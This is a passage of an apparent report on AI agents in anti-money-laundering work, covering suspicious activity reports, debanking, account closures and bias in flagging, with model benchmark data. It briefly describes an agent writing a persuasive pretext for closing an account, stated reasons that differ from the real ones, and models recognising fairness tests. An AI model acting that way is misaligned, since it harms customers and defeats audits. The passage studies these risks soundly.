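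Banks may also face lower penalties for missing illicit transactions. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would judge banks' programmes on effectiveness "rather than mere technical compliance", as its director put it in *Opening Statement of Andrea Gacki* (2026). FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks cannot detect and report every illicit transaction. The rule would also require bank regulators to consult FinCEN before taking significant enforcement action (JD Supra, *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, 2026). The proposal is close to what Takáts recommended. It was still not final in late October 2026, when Haque (2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker, in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*.

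The proposal keeps the $5,000 threshold for SARs, which disappointed the two chairmen. Gacki told Congress in July that the Treasury might still raise the reporting thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

### Innocent people in the database

Extra reports do harm even if the police never open them, because they put more honest customers into the database. The hypothetical bank puts in 990 honest customers when it reports only strong suspicions and 9,900 when it reports everything. That is 891 more honest customers for each additional launderer it reports.

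In the one public case Takáts mentions, newspapers found out that Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, had been falsely reported for money laundering. Marta's report would stay secret, but her bank could probably still ask her about the wires. US regulators made clear in September 2026 that a bank may discuss possible fraud with the subject of a SAR if it does not reveal the report, according to Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*.

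FinCEN's search tool lets 464 federal, state and local agencies look up suspicion reports on a person. Two reports on the same person from different banks would look to a detective like independent confirmation, even if the same language model wrote both and made the same mistake in each.

*Testimony of Carole House* (House, 2026), given to Congress, described privacy protection as ensuring that only people with lawful authority see sensitive financial information. That would stop a curious official from looking up a neighbour, but it would not help Marta, because the detective has that authority and the problem is the report's description of her.

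Deleting old reports that never matched anything would help Marta more. But a weak report is valuable mainly because somebody may connect it with another one years later, so deleting it early would remove much of the reason for filing it. Nothing prompts the bank to correct the report either, since it rarely learns whether its suspicion was right. The surest protection for someone like her is for the bank not to file a weak report in the first place, which is less likely when reports take little effort to draft.

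## How a flag can cost people their bank accounts

A SAR goes to the authorities, but the bank keeps a copy and may use it when deciding whether to keep the customer. If Marta's bank closes her shop's account, she has nowhere to deposit her takings and no easy way to pay the seamstress until another bank accepts her.

Debanking means closing or refusing a person's or organisation's account for any reason. De-risking means refusing or dropping whole categories of customers to avoid risk instead of judging them one by one. If a bank drops every cash-heavy shop in the city, including Marta's, it debanks her by de-risking. It would still be debanking her, but not de-risking, if it read her file and closed her account because of the wires abroad.

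American politicians often use "debanking" more narrowly, to mean closing accounts over a customer's politics, religion or lawful but unpopular business. Debanking in the broad sense is justified when the bank has looked at the individual customer and found good reasons to end the relationship, such as strong evidence of fraud.

A freeze temporarily stops a customer from using an account. It is in principle less serious than a closure because the bank can lift it, but a shop that can't pay its rent for six weeks may not survive.

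Banks also close accounts for commercial reasons, such as when an account is unused or costs more than it earns. This overlaps with de-risking, since checking customers for crime costs money. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) accepts in *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) that banks may drop customers they consider uneconomical, unless the law entitles those customers to a basic account. A bank that drops all pawnbrokers as uneconomical can truthfully call it a commercial decision, but it is still de-risking if no pawnbroker's own record could have changed the outcome.

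### Four hard cases

A bank may decide to stop serving remittance firms, which send migrants' wages to their families abroad, and close a firm's account without finding anything wrong with the firm. This is plain de-risking, and the firm can't usefully respond, because evidence about its own controls has no bearing on a decision about its sector. Such a decision doesn't have to appear in a written policy. Several UK account providers told the FCA that they would in theory accept adult entertainment businesses, but the regulator found examples of the same providers refusing or closing those accounts.

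Suppose a charity pays local partners in a war zone. The bank asks who finally received the money, the charity can't get receipts out of a besieged town, and the bank closes the account. If no charity working there could produce the receipts, the demand excludes all of them, so it seems right to call this de-risking. On a literal reading it isn't, because the bank judged this particular charity. The charity has also done nothing suspicious. It failed to complete the bank's checks, which the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) calls "materially different" from a suspicion of crime. Sometimes it is the bank that has difficulty completing the checks, as with one charity that had more than 100 trustees to check.

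A bank that refuses a politician an account because its staff dislike the politician's views is debanking them with no crime-related justification. UK law forbids banks to deny consumers a personal account over lawful political views, though this rule does not cover payment firms. Such cases are harder to recognise in practice because politicians attract extra money-laundering checks, which the bank can cite instead. The best test would be whether the bank accepts another politician with the same finances but opposite views. The same kind of counterfactual check can reveal that an AI agent's stated reasons are not the ones behind its decision.

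Suppose a student receives £2,000 from a stranger, keeps £100 and sends on the rest, and the money turns out to come from a fraud. The suspicion rests on the student's own transactions, so closing the account could be justified. But money mules do not always know the money is stolen. The stranger may have told the student that the payment was a mistake and that the £100 was a thank-you for returning it. An agent that reads only the bank statement would see the same two transactions either way. Freezing the account would stop the money while someone asked the student what happened, and a warning might then be enough.

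### From an alert to a closed account

Suppose Marta's bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on her this October, and her Halloween takings trigger another alert a year later. Under the bank's internal rules, once a customer has two SARs, a committee decides whether to close the account. The bank waits for a second report so that no one loses an account over one mistake.

An agent could remove most of that protection by reading its first report and repeating the conclusion. If an agent wrongly reports 10 percent of the honest customers it investigates, 1 in 10 of those investigated twice would then reach the committee, compared with 1 in 100 if the two investigations were independent. The bank could reduce this risk by hiding the first report until the agent has reached a view on the new evidence.

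The committee also considers money. Suppose Marta's account earns the bank $400 a year, and she now needs four reviews a year, each costing $180 in staff time. The bank then loses $320 a year on her, which gives it a reason to close the account even if everyone on the committee thinks she is honest. If an agent cuts the cost of a review to $20, the bank makes $320 a year on her instead.

The best argument that agents could reduce de-risking is that they could read each firm's file at very little cost, so a bank could afford to judge remittance firms one at a time and keep the good ones. Small cash-heavy businesses in the UK have reported that banks refuse them because of the perceived cost of compliance.

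The bank also has to consider the risk of a penalty. If the committee thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that keeping Marta will lead to a $500,000 penalty, that risk has an expected cost of $500 a year. Even with cheap reviews, the bank would then expect to lose $180 a year on her. To keep the account, it needs reviews good enough to lower its estimate of the risk, and the seamstress's invoices are the evidence that would lower it.

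FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four US banking regulators, explains that the secrecy of suspicious activity reports covers the report and not the transactions behind it. Many banks have treated that secrecy as a reason to say nothing. A bank may ask a customer where money came from, what a payment was for and who received it. It may also tell the customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. It may do both even if a well-informed customer could guess that a report exists.

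The statement does not require banks to explain anything, but the law firm Sidley points out that a bank can no longer cite SAR secrecy as its reason for silence. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, wants regulators to make explanations mandatory. An explanation would help Marta, but it would also show a real launderer which transactions raised suspicion.

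An agent could make these conversations much cheaper by drafting the questions and reading the invoices the customer sends back. It would have to do this without revealing to the customer that its files contain a suspicious activity report (SAR).

### What happened when UK firms automated only the flags

UK payment firms and new app-based banks had a version of this problem before language-model agents existed. In 2018 the FCA began to notice complaints about long, unexplained account freezes. Complaints to the FCA and the ombudsman grew significantly in the second half of 2019 and rapidly in early 2020.

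The FCA found that many of the freezes arose because customers could open accounts, and automated monitoring could freeze them, much faster than firms could investigate. Some investigations were slow because the team was too small or inexperienced. Some firms restricted accounts before fully investigating the activity and kept them frozen until the investigation ended. Firms did not tell customers why, because they feared committing the crime of tipping off.

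The firms also sent the National Crime Agency many more requests for consent to handle suspect money. These requests often concerned very small sums that were unlikely to lead to police action, and the number of requests slowed the process while customers' money stayed frozen. Banks could release up to £250 without consent, but payment firms could not until Parliament changed the law in 2021.

An agent that only raises flags and drafts consent requests could repeat the same problem on a larger scale. If it also investigates, it could shorten the freezes, since slow investigation was a large part of the problem. To fix this at the new banks it examined, the FCA eventually sent in outside reviewers and had the banks rebuild their controls, which took until spring 2023.

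### How many accounts banks close, and why

The broadest figures come from the FCA's 2023 review, which covered 34 firms, including banks with over 90 percent of the UK market for current accounts. The FCA asked how many applications they refused and how many accounts they froze or closed between July 2022 and June 2023. The table gives the range for the middle half of the firms. Basic accounts are free and have no overdraft. The nine largest banks and building societies must offer them to eligible people who can't get another account.

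| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Basic accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications refused | 0.1–6.7% | 0.2–11.4% | 1.0–35.7% |
| Accounts frozen | 0.1–2.3% | 0.05–1.8% | 0.03–1.8% |
| Accounts closed | 0.2–3.4% | 1.0–6.9% | 0.4–1.8% |

These ranges cannot be used to calculate a national total. Some firms counted customers while others counted accounts, and the FCA discarded some answers because they implied rates above 100 percent. The ranges also give small firms the same weight as large ones. The 35.7 percent figure for basic accounts mostly reflects how firms record applications. Some firms check for financial crime before a basic account application begins, so people who fail the check are not counted as refusals.

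These faults cannot easily explain why payment firms tend to close a much larger share of accounts than banks do. The middle half of banks and building societies closed between 0.1 and 2.6 percent of personal accounts, while the middle half of payment firms closed between 2.4 and 44.9 percent. The FCA thinks this is partly because payment firms check customers less at the start and find problems later. It also says many people have an ordinary bank account as well and use their payment account for a single purpose, such as sending money abroad, so losing it may do less harm.

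The most common reasons for refusing, freezing and closing accounts were financial crime concerns and dormancy. Nobody can reliably say what percentage of closures crime controls caused. Several firms put more than half of their personal account freezes under "other", and the financial crime category includes both suspected crime and missing paperwork. When the FCA returned to the subject in 2024, several firms checked their case files by hand and had to change the reasons they had given.

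Among business customers, firms reported the most refusals, freezes and closures for digital asset companies, non-profit organisations and trustees. That ranking may partly reflect which groups firms keep records on. The FCA's list of customer groups did not include remittance firms.

The causes of account closures are even less clear from US figures. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reports that more than 20,000 consumers abruptly lost their accounts in the months before June 2026. The experts believe that banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies. If they are right, these closures differ from those prompted by money-laundering alerts, but the experts are inferring the banks' motives.

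No one knows how many closures began with an investigating agent. The FCA's figures end in mid-2023, too early to show much about agents, and they do not separate closures by the kind of software involved. More recent figures alone would not solve this, because a bank that records the reason for a closure as "other" will not be able to find out later whether an agent's mistaken escalation started it. To trace such cases, banks would need to link each closure to the alerts and reports behind it, and record which of those an agent wrote.

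### The dispute over political closures

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (Federal Register, 2025), that told regulators to remove "reputation risk", the risk that a customer will damage the bank's good name, from their guidance and examination manuals. Regulators also had to look for banks that had refused people over their politics, religion or lawful business. According to the Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb de-banking practices*, penalties could include fines, and regulators were to send cases about religion to the Attorney General.

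The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of documents from the nine largest national banks, and published its main findings in October 2026. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) reports that between 2020 and September 2025, all nine had policies that may have led them to deny or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful business. Some policies restricted whole sectors, including coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

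*Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes several individual cases, involving customers on both sides of American politics. PNC refused a media company a line of credit after employees objected to its conservative owners. Capital One turned away a gun rights organisation and organisations that support abortion rights. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused services to a conservative retailer, and its employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records.

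The report is good evidence that some discriminatory refusals happened, though Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, went further and called it "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The OCC could not establish how common the refusals were, and not every case showed that politics was the cause. For example, TD Bank worried about the views of an anti-immigration group that wanted a pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. Some of the cases concern loans, whereas debanking usually means losing an account.

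The UK's review reached a different result. Firms reported four cases in which they had listed a customer's opinions as the reason for acting, and four complaints of this kind. The FCA followed these up and found that most concerned behaviour such as racist language towards staff. Its second review, in 2024, again found no political closures. British banks may behave differently, but the methods also differed. The FCA relied on firms' own data and fairly small samples of case files, and a file review would miss a political motive that employees had removed from the record.

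The America First Policy Institute's *Inside the White House's executive order on debanking* (2025), which supports the US order, says that outdated money-laundering rules make harmless transactions look criminal and often force banks to close accounts. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group critical of the order, argues that reputation risk has damaged banks before and will do so again whether or not supervisors watch for it. The group also says that digital asset firms and their backers are behind the calls for supervisors to drop it.

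The banks take a position between these. The Bank Policy Institute says banks want to serve as many lawful customers as they can, and JPMorgan agrees with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny made banks too cautious. Trump sued JPMorgan in January 2026, alleging that it closed his accounts for political reasons, which the bank denies.

In 2026 three federal regulators, including the OCC, adopted final rules barring themselves from pushing banks to drop customers over their views, or solely because a customer's lawful but politically disfavoured business might harm the bank's reputation. The rules don't restrict banks' own decisions, though Gould is considering further changes.

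The rules also leave crime controls in place. The OCC accepts that money-laundering requirements can justify refusing a customer, but warns that banks may use them as a "pretext". An investigating agent would make a pretext easier to produce. Almost any business account contains some unusual payments, and an employee who wants to drop a customer could ask an agent to look for grounds to close the account. The agent might then write a persuasive report based on real transactions that doesn't show why anyone looked. A bank could make this harder by recording who started each investigation and what instructions the agent received.

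### Notice periods and remedies

To protect customers, UK regulations made in June 2025 require a bank to give 90 days' notice before closing an account, instead of two months, and to provide an explanation detailed and specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. The rules apply only to open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), so customers with older contracts do not get the longer notice.

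There are exceptions for crime. The law firm TLT's *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes* lists several cases in which a bank needs to give no notice:

- Money-laundering rules require the bank to stop dealing with the customer, for example because it cannot complete its checks.
- Immigration law requires it to close the account.
- It reasonably believes that somebody is using the account in connection with a serious crime.

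Parliament had good reason for the last exception, since 90 days' warning would give a launderer time to empty the account. But the exceptions cover much of what banks mean by financial crime concerns, which are among the main reasons for closures. The protection is therefore weakest for the people an investigating agent is most likely to flag. Marta could lose her account at once if the agent's write-up persuades the bank that she is laundering drug money, but she would get three months' notice and an explanation if the write-up showed only that her account was uneconomical. Banks that use agents should be especially careful about who checks a finding of serious crime before they close an account without notice.

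UK customers can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and individuals, small businesses and small charities. The ombudsman can order compensation for financial loss or distress, and can tell the bank to reopen the account. The bank must comply if the customer accepts the decision.

The ombudsman has a team for account closures that can consider sensitive evidence about financial crime. This solves part of the secrecy problem, because someone outside the bank can examine the suspicion without revealing all of it to the customer. The ombudsman can also hear from both Marta and the bank, so it can learn about facts the agent may have left out of the file, such as Marta's seamstress. But the decision may come too late to save a small shop.

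Someone who loses an ordinary account may still be able to get a basic one. A bank cannot refuse a basic account because of reputation risk, so someone it dropped for that reason alone should usually qualify, but it can refuse one over financial crime concerns. The FCA found no evidence that banks told customers about basic accounts when closing their accounts for reputational reasons, and it now expects banks to consider whether such customers are eligible.

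Basic accounts are also only for individuals. If Marta's shop were in the UK, she might get one for herself, but no bank would have to give one to the shop. In Belgium, businesses have a right to an account too, and France gives residents a right to an account and a quick way to appeal closures. The FCA has left the decision on whether the UK should create a similar right to the government and Parliament.

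## Whether some groups are suspected more than others

Wrong flags, and the lost accounts that can follow, may affect some groups of honest customers more than others. US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or national origin. A bank would do this if it told its agent to escalate customers with Arabic names. Disparate impact means that a practice is neutral on its face but burdens one protected group more than others. A rule that escalates every new account receiving money from abroad mentions no group, but it will catch far more immigrants than other people. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in lending, where these doctrines are well developed, a firm can defend a disparate impact by showing a legitimate business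 need for the practice.

The law on disparate treatment emphasises intent, which makes it hard to apply to investigating agents. An agent might escalate a customer's case because of the customer's name, even though its instructions never mention names and nobody at the bank wanted it to.

A gap in flag rates between groups doesn't prove discrimination, since one group may make more unusual payments or include more launderers. Comparing how often honest members of each group are flagged would be more useful, but banks rarely know who is honest. Researchers can instead ask what the software would have done if the same customer had belonged to a different group.

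### Separating the group from the behaviour

A customer's group can influence flagging in two ways. The software may react to the group itself or to behaviour that is more common in that group. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026), Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and the bank UBS show how to measure the two effects separately.

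Write $F(g,h)$ for the share of people flagged when the software sees them as members of group $g$ but they behave like members of group $h$. If $a$ is the group of interest and $r$ is a reference group, then

$$\underbrace{F(a,a)-F(r,r)}_{\text{total effect}}=\underbrace{F(a,r)-F(r,r)}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{F(a,a)-F(a,r)}_{\text{effect through behaviour}}$$

Take a hypothetical bank with many student customers, all of them honest. Its software looks for new accounts that receive transfers from abroad:

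| | Share who show the pattern | Flagged if they show it | Flagged if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| International students | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| Domestic students | 10% | 10% | 2% |

The software flags 13.6 percent of international students (60 percent of them at a rate of 20 percent, and the other 40 percent at a rate of 4 percent) and 2.8 percent of domestic students, so the total effect of being an international student is 10.8 percentage points. If international students behaved like domestic ones, the software would still flag 5.6 percent of them. The direct effect is therefore 2.8 points (5.6 minus 2.8), and the other 8 points come from differences in behaviour.

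How much of the gap nationality accounts for depends on whose behaviour the bank holds fixed. The bank could put it at only a quarter. Yet if the software ignored nationality and the international students kept behaving as they do now, their flag rate would halve, from 13.6 to 6.8 percent. There is no single correct split because nationality and behaviour reinforce each other here. If the bank reports only the smaller figure, it is choosing the one that makes it look better.

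### International students

Multerer and colleagues usually count a direct effect of group membership as unfair and an effect through behaviour as possibly acceptable. International students are a hard case for this view. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, publishes warning signs for banks. A common one is a new account held by a non-domestic customer, which describes a student who arrived in September and lives on money from their parents.

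The pattern is also much weaker evidence against an international student. Suppose that 90 percent of launderers in both groups show it. Only 10 percent of honest domestic students do, so the pattern multiplies the odds that a domestic student is a launderer by nine. But 60 percent of honest international students show it, so it multiplies their odds by only 1.5. Software that looks at behaviour alone treats both students the same, so being international has no direct effect on its rating, but it rates the international student as more suspicious than the evidence justifies.

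To correct this, the bank has to consider who the customer is, but it doesn't need their nationality. University enrolment explains the transfers better than nationality does, and it would explain them equally well for a domestic student whose parents had moved abroad.

An agent can find innocent explanations that a fixed rule would miss, which is one of the better arguments for using agents to investigate. For example, a rule that flags repeated transfers from abroad would flag a foreign student whose parent pays the university fees. An agent can read the university's letter and notice that the same parent sends money just before fees are due. However, an agent could also read the file and list "foreign national" as a reason for suspicion.

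Even if the agent adds no bias of its own, the gap in the alerts carries through to its escalations. Suppose it wrongly escalates 10 percent of the honest students with alerts in each group. About 1.4 percent of all international students would then be wrongly sent to an investigator, compared with 0.3 percent of domestic students. If the agent wrongly escalated honest international students with alerts at twice the domestic rate, the international figure would double to about 2.8 percent.

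### How three detectors used country data

Multerer and colleagues tested their method on three detectors, the kind of software that raises the alerts an agent later sees. Banks' records are confidential, so the researchers used a simulated dataset from IBM with about 5 million payments, of which 0.1 percent were laundering. The data didn't include countries, so they assigned one to each account based on bank names and payment currencies. They also gave each account a behaviour score based on the number and size of the payments it made.

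One detector combined many simple decision trees. The other two, GIN and PNA, were graph neural networks, which also learn from who pays whom. The researchers trained each detector with and without the country and behaviour data, then changed the sender's country to the US and recorded any change in the flags.

The flip rate, the share of payments whose verdict changed, was 0.15 percent for the trees, 0.21 percent for GIN and 0.14 percent for PNA. Because laundering detectors flag only a tiny share of payments, even these low rates could mean that country decided many of the flags. The flip rate does not show whether a change helped or hurt the sender.

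The split into direct and behavioural effects is more informative. In the table, an effect of 0.5 means a country's payments get 50 percent more flags than they would if they came from the US. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Detector | F1 without the extra data | F1 with it | Direct effect, range over 21 countries | Median effect through behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
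| Decision trees | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.53 to 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.79 to 5.90 | −0.14 |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 to 0.46 | −0.15 |

GIN gained the most from the extra data and had by far the largest direct effects, in both directions. The country label alone cut flags on Canadian payments by 79 percent and multiplied flags on Saudi payments almost sevenfold. The countries are labels on simulated accounts, so these results don't describe real Canadians or Saudis. In the simulated data, 0.45 percent of Saudi payments were laundering, compared with 0.10 percent of American ones, so GIN had learned a real pattern. But the other 99.55 percent of Saudi payments were not laundering, and the country label can't distinguish them from the ones that were.

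Multerer and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in these results. GIN's results fit that interpretation, but PNA was the most accurate of the three detectors and relied on country much less. A bank with a detector like GIN could look for a better one before accepting that catching launderers requires unfairness. The results cover only three detectors and one simulated dataset, so they don't firmly establish either that there is a trade-off or that a better detector would avoid it.

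The method also depends on what the researchers count as behaviour. They changed the country and the behaviour score but not the currency of each payment, so a payment relabelled from Japanese to American could still be in yen. A detector that used currency to identify foreigners would have passed this test.

### Names on a bank statement

A language model can guess a person's nationality from their name, even when nationality has been removed from the file. Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) tested this at the British bank NatWest in *Obscured but Not Erased*. They asked models questions such as which of two people had been arrested over links to organised crime. The text did not give the answer, so the only correct reply was "unknown". When they replaced nationalities with typical first names, GPT-4o still made 68 percent as many errors as before and its smaller version 76 percent, though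 both models are now old.

*MortarBench*, a newer test, comes closer to a bank's work. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) built it with the company Tidalwave to evaluate AI assistants for mortgage lenders. They took synthetic US bank statements and added a deposit labelled "ACH CREDIT", an ordinary electronic payment, followed by a person's name. Then they asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin. The models picked out 15.7 percent of the deposits with English names and 74.0 percent of those with non-English names.

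Much of this gap depends on the script. The table shows how often each model classified a deposit from a named person as possibly foreign:

| Model | English | Spanish and French | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, original script | The same three, in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% |
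| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 100% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 77% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Average | 15.7% | 46.4% | 92.4% | 52.9% |

A name in Arabic script would be unusual on an American bank statement, so a model has some reason to treat the payment as foreign. The last column is a fairer test because the names are written in Latin letters. This lowered the average to 52.9 percent, still more than three times the rate for English names. GPT-5.5 showed no gap with Latin letters, so the bias is not inevitable.

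The question asked only what "could be" foreign, which invites a long list, and calling a deposit foreign doesn't mean calling it suspicious. But foreign transfers are among the warning signs that an investigating agent looks for. Suppose an American with a new account gets rent every month from a flatmate called Ahmed, who also banks in the US. If the agent mistakes these deposits for foreign ones because of his name, its report will describe a new account with regular transfers from abroad. The report will present this as a concern about behaviour, so an examiner would have to trace the sender's bank to find the mistake.

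Toles and colleagues also tested how models treat hawala and similar systems, in which a broker takes cash in one country and a partner pays it out in another. Criminals sometimes use these systems, and so do many low-paid migrants sending money home. The researchers asked the models questions unrelated to foreign payments and measured how often they included a transfer in their answers, rightly or wrongly. Gemini included transfers labelled with these systems 23 percentage points more often than those labelled with ordinary foreign payment services, while Claude included them 7 points less often. These rates come from only a handful of questions, so one changed answer can move them a lot. Unlike a person's name, hawala is also a way of moving money, so a bank may have good reason to look at it more closely.

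### A confidence threshold

Toles and colleagues found a fairly simple way to reduce the bias. The model lists every transaction that might be relevant and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, where 5 means it made no assumptions. A program then drops every transaction rated below 5. If the model has only a surname to go on, it should give a low rating, because it has to assume that people with foreign names bank abroad.

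For personal names, the threshold cut the average gap between English and non-English names from 58.3 to 33.1 points. All of the remaining gap came from names in their original non-Latin scripts. No model flagged any Spanish or French name, and the average flag rate for names converted to Latin letters fell to about 3 percent. The threshold helped less with company names. For Claude and Kimi, the company gap widened because they stopped flagging English names but kept flagging most of the others.

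A strict threshold can also make a model leave out transactions that matter. On the benchmark's ordinary questions about lists of transactions, GPT-5.5 left out a correct transaction 7.7 percent of the time with the threshold and 1.3 percent without it. A mortgage lender may accept that error rate, but in a money-laundering investigation the missing transaction could be the important one. Payment records often show where the sender's account is held, so it would be safer for the bank to look this up than to ask a model to guess.

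The test used ten names per language, so one name changes a model's rate by 10 points. The direction of the average gap is still clear, but the ranking of the models is less so.

### An audit that found almost nothing

The best evidence on the other side comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models with 40,726 requests to judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. The applications were identical except for names that suggested a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four.

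Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons before collecting the data. None showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two of the 36 would be expected to look significant by chance. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.05 points higher than White applicants on the five-point scale, and their shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower. Position in the list had a larger estimated effect than any name did, though they could not tell from the data which mattered more.

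Newer models can't fully explain the difference from MortarBench, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It classified every deposit with a name in Arabic script as possibly foreign, yet showed no clear preference between Black and White job applicants. The other information available in each task probably matters more. A loan application contains an income, debts and a payment history, and the name adds nothing useful, whereas on the bank statement the name was almost the only clue to where the deposit came from.

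An investigating agent makes dozens of small judgements about what each payment is, often from a few words, and then one overall judgement about the customer. An audit of the overall judgement could find no bias if the file already lists Ahmed's rent as foreign income, because that error stays the same whichever name is tested. The audit also didn't test Arabic names or religion, the focus of most complaints about banks.

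### How a test can create or hide bias

Vohra and Ravikiran ran into several traps that a bank testing its own agent could also fall into:

- When they showed a model the same application under four names, it always gave all four the same rank. It did this too when the applications differed only in a hobby. Asked what such a request was for, models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. A tie therefore reveals little about how a model treats customers one at a time.
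- To hide the purpose, they mixed applications of different quality. Models then volunteered that it was a bias test only 2 percent of the time. But when the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, models chose it for 70 percent of these disguised tests, and for 74 percent of similar ones with no racial contrast in them.
- In one extra experiment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had accidentally paired their names with weaker applications. On shared applications the difference fell to 0.01.

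The researchers also planted biases of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their method would find them. It recovered the larger ones but could not reliably detect the smallest. Their result is therefore much stronger evidence against a large bias than against a small one. In the lending and triage rankings, penalties larger than those an earlier study reported remain possible.

Even a small bias can affect many people at a bank's scale. If an agent wrongly escalates 10 percent of honest customers in one group and 11 percent in another, a test on a few hundred files would probably miss the difference. Across 100,000 alerts on honest members of the second group, that difference would put 1,000 more people under investigation.

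### What customers report

Surveys of bank customers show who feels unfairly suspected, but not whether they are right. More than a quarter of US Muslims in a 2022 poll had faced problems with banking, according to *Crackdown Déjà Vu* (2024) by ISPU, a research institute that studies American Muslims. ISPU also found that Muslims were the faith group most likely to report such problems. People have trouble with banks for many reasons, so this figure alone is weak evidence of discrimination.

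ISPU reports that among people who had faced problems, 24 percent of Muslims said they were told that a keyword in their transaction was a red flag, compared with 4 percent of the general public. Keyword filtering is a plausible way for a neutral system to burden one group, because a filter that looks for words connected with terrorism or sanctioned places will also catch charity donations and the names of relatives.

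A Dutch customer described something similar in a KPMG (2024) study for the Dutch finance ministry. The customer said that people in their community collect a lot of money for charity, and that others often link it to Hamas, especially during Ramadan. Muslims traditionally give more during that month, which explains a rise in donations much as Halloween explains Marta's cash. An agent that knows about Halloween but not Ramadan will clear Marta and escalate the customer with the Ramadan donations.

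The size of the problem in the Netherlands is uncertain. According to a letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Financiën (2024), one in ten customers experienced discrimination, rising to one in three among those with a non-Western migration background. A follow-up survey for the ministry by Hollander and van Werkhooven (2025) found a share of 9 percent among people with a non-European background, down from 14 percent a year earlier. The 14 percent figure is hard to reconcile with one in three for the same year, even allowing for the different definition of the group. Two measurements are also too few to show a trend. Respondents mostly complained of excessive checks.

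In a study of its members, the Dutch banks' association notes that perceived discrimination differs from actual discrimination (NVB, 2024). Customers may blame prejudice for a check that everyone gets, but they may also miss real discrimination. If a bank secretly files a suspicious activity report (SAR) on someone because of their name, that person will never know and will tell a survey that they have had no trouble.

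The Dutch central bank (DNB) studied 25 banks in 2024 and followed up in *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025). It made recommendations even though it does not supervise compliance with the ban on discrimination. According to a note by the Ministerie van Financiën (2025), banks had made progress but payment firms lagged behind them. The ministry expected the banks' association to publish a standard in early 2026 for avoiding discrimination in money-laundering checks.

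None of these studies compares how often banks flag people from different groups who behave the same way. Only the banks have the records needed for that comparison.

### Why banks rarely measure the gap

US lenders have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades, so banks know how to do it. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people involved in this work, including engineers, lawyers and regulators. Every lender covered by the law had a team for it. Staff typically start by rating how much harm a model could do. They then check whether any input reveals race or sex, or stands in for them, and sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. For the riskiest models, they compare outcomes between groups. If they find a gap, they look for a model that performs about as well with less disparity, most often by removing one input at a time.

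One lawyer interviewed said that without the legal risk, their firm would skip the review altogether. They worried more about regular visits from examiners than about lawsuits. Another lawyer said that testing without a legal duty could even increase a firm's risk, presumably because it creates a record of problems that the firm then has to fix or defend.

The study covers lending, but its findings suggest why unequal treatment gets less attention in crime controls. Banks face strong pressure from examiners to catch launderers, and much less pressure to show that they treat groups equally when deciding whom to suspect. Lenders also eventually learn who repaid. One firm in the study compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treated a match as a justification for the disparity. A bank can't do this with laundering, because it rarely finds out which of its suspicions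 were right.

Methods for comparing how lenders treat different groups can also mislead when applied to flags. A common measure divides one group's rate of good outcomes by another's. In the student example, international students are almost five times as likely as domestic students to be flagged. But 86.4 percent of international students and 97.2 percent of domestic students are not flagged, so the measure gives a ratio of 0.89, which looks close to equal. For rare harms, a bank should compare the rates of harm.

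### Measuring disparity without group data

A bank that wants to measure whether it flags some groups more than others usually doesn't know its customers' race or religion. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally lack self-reported data on race, so they estimate it from customers' surnames and addresses, using census figures on the race of people with each surname and in each area.

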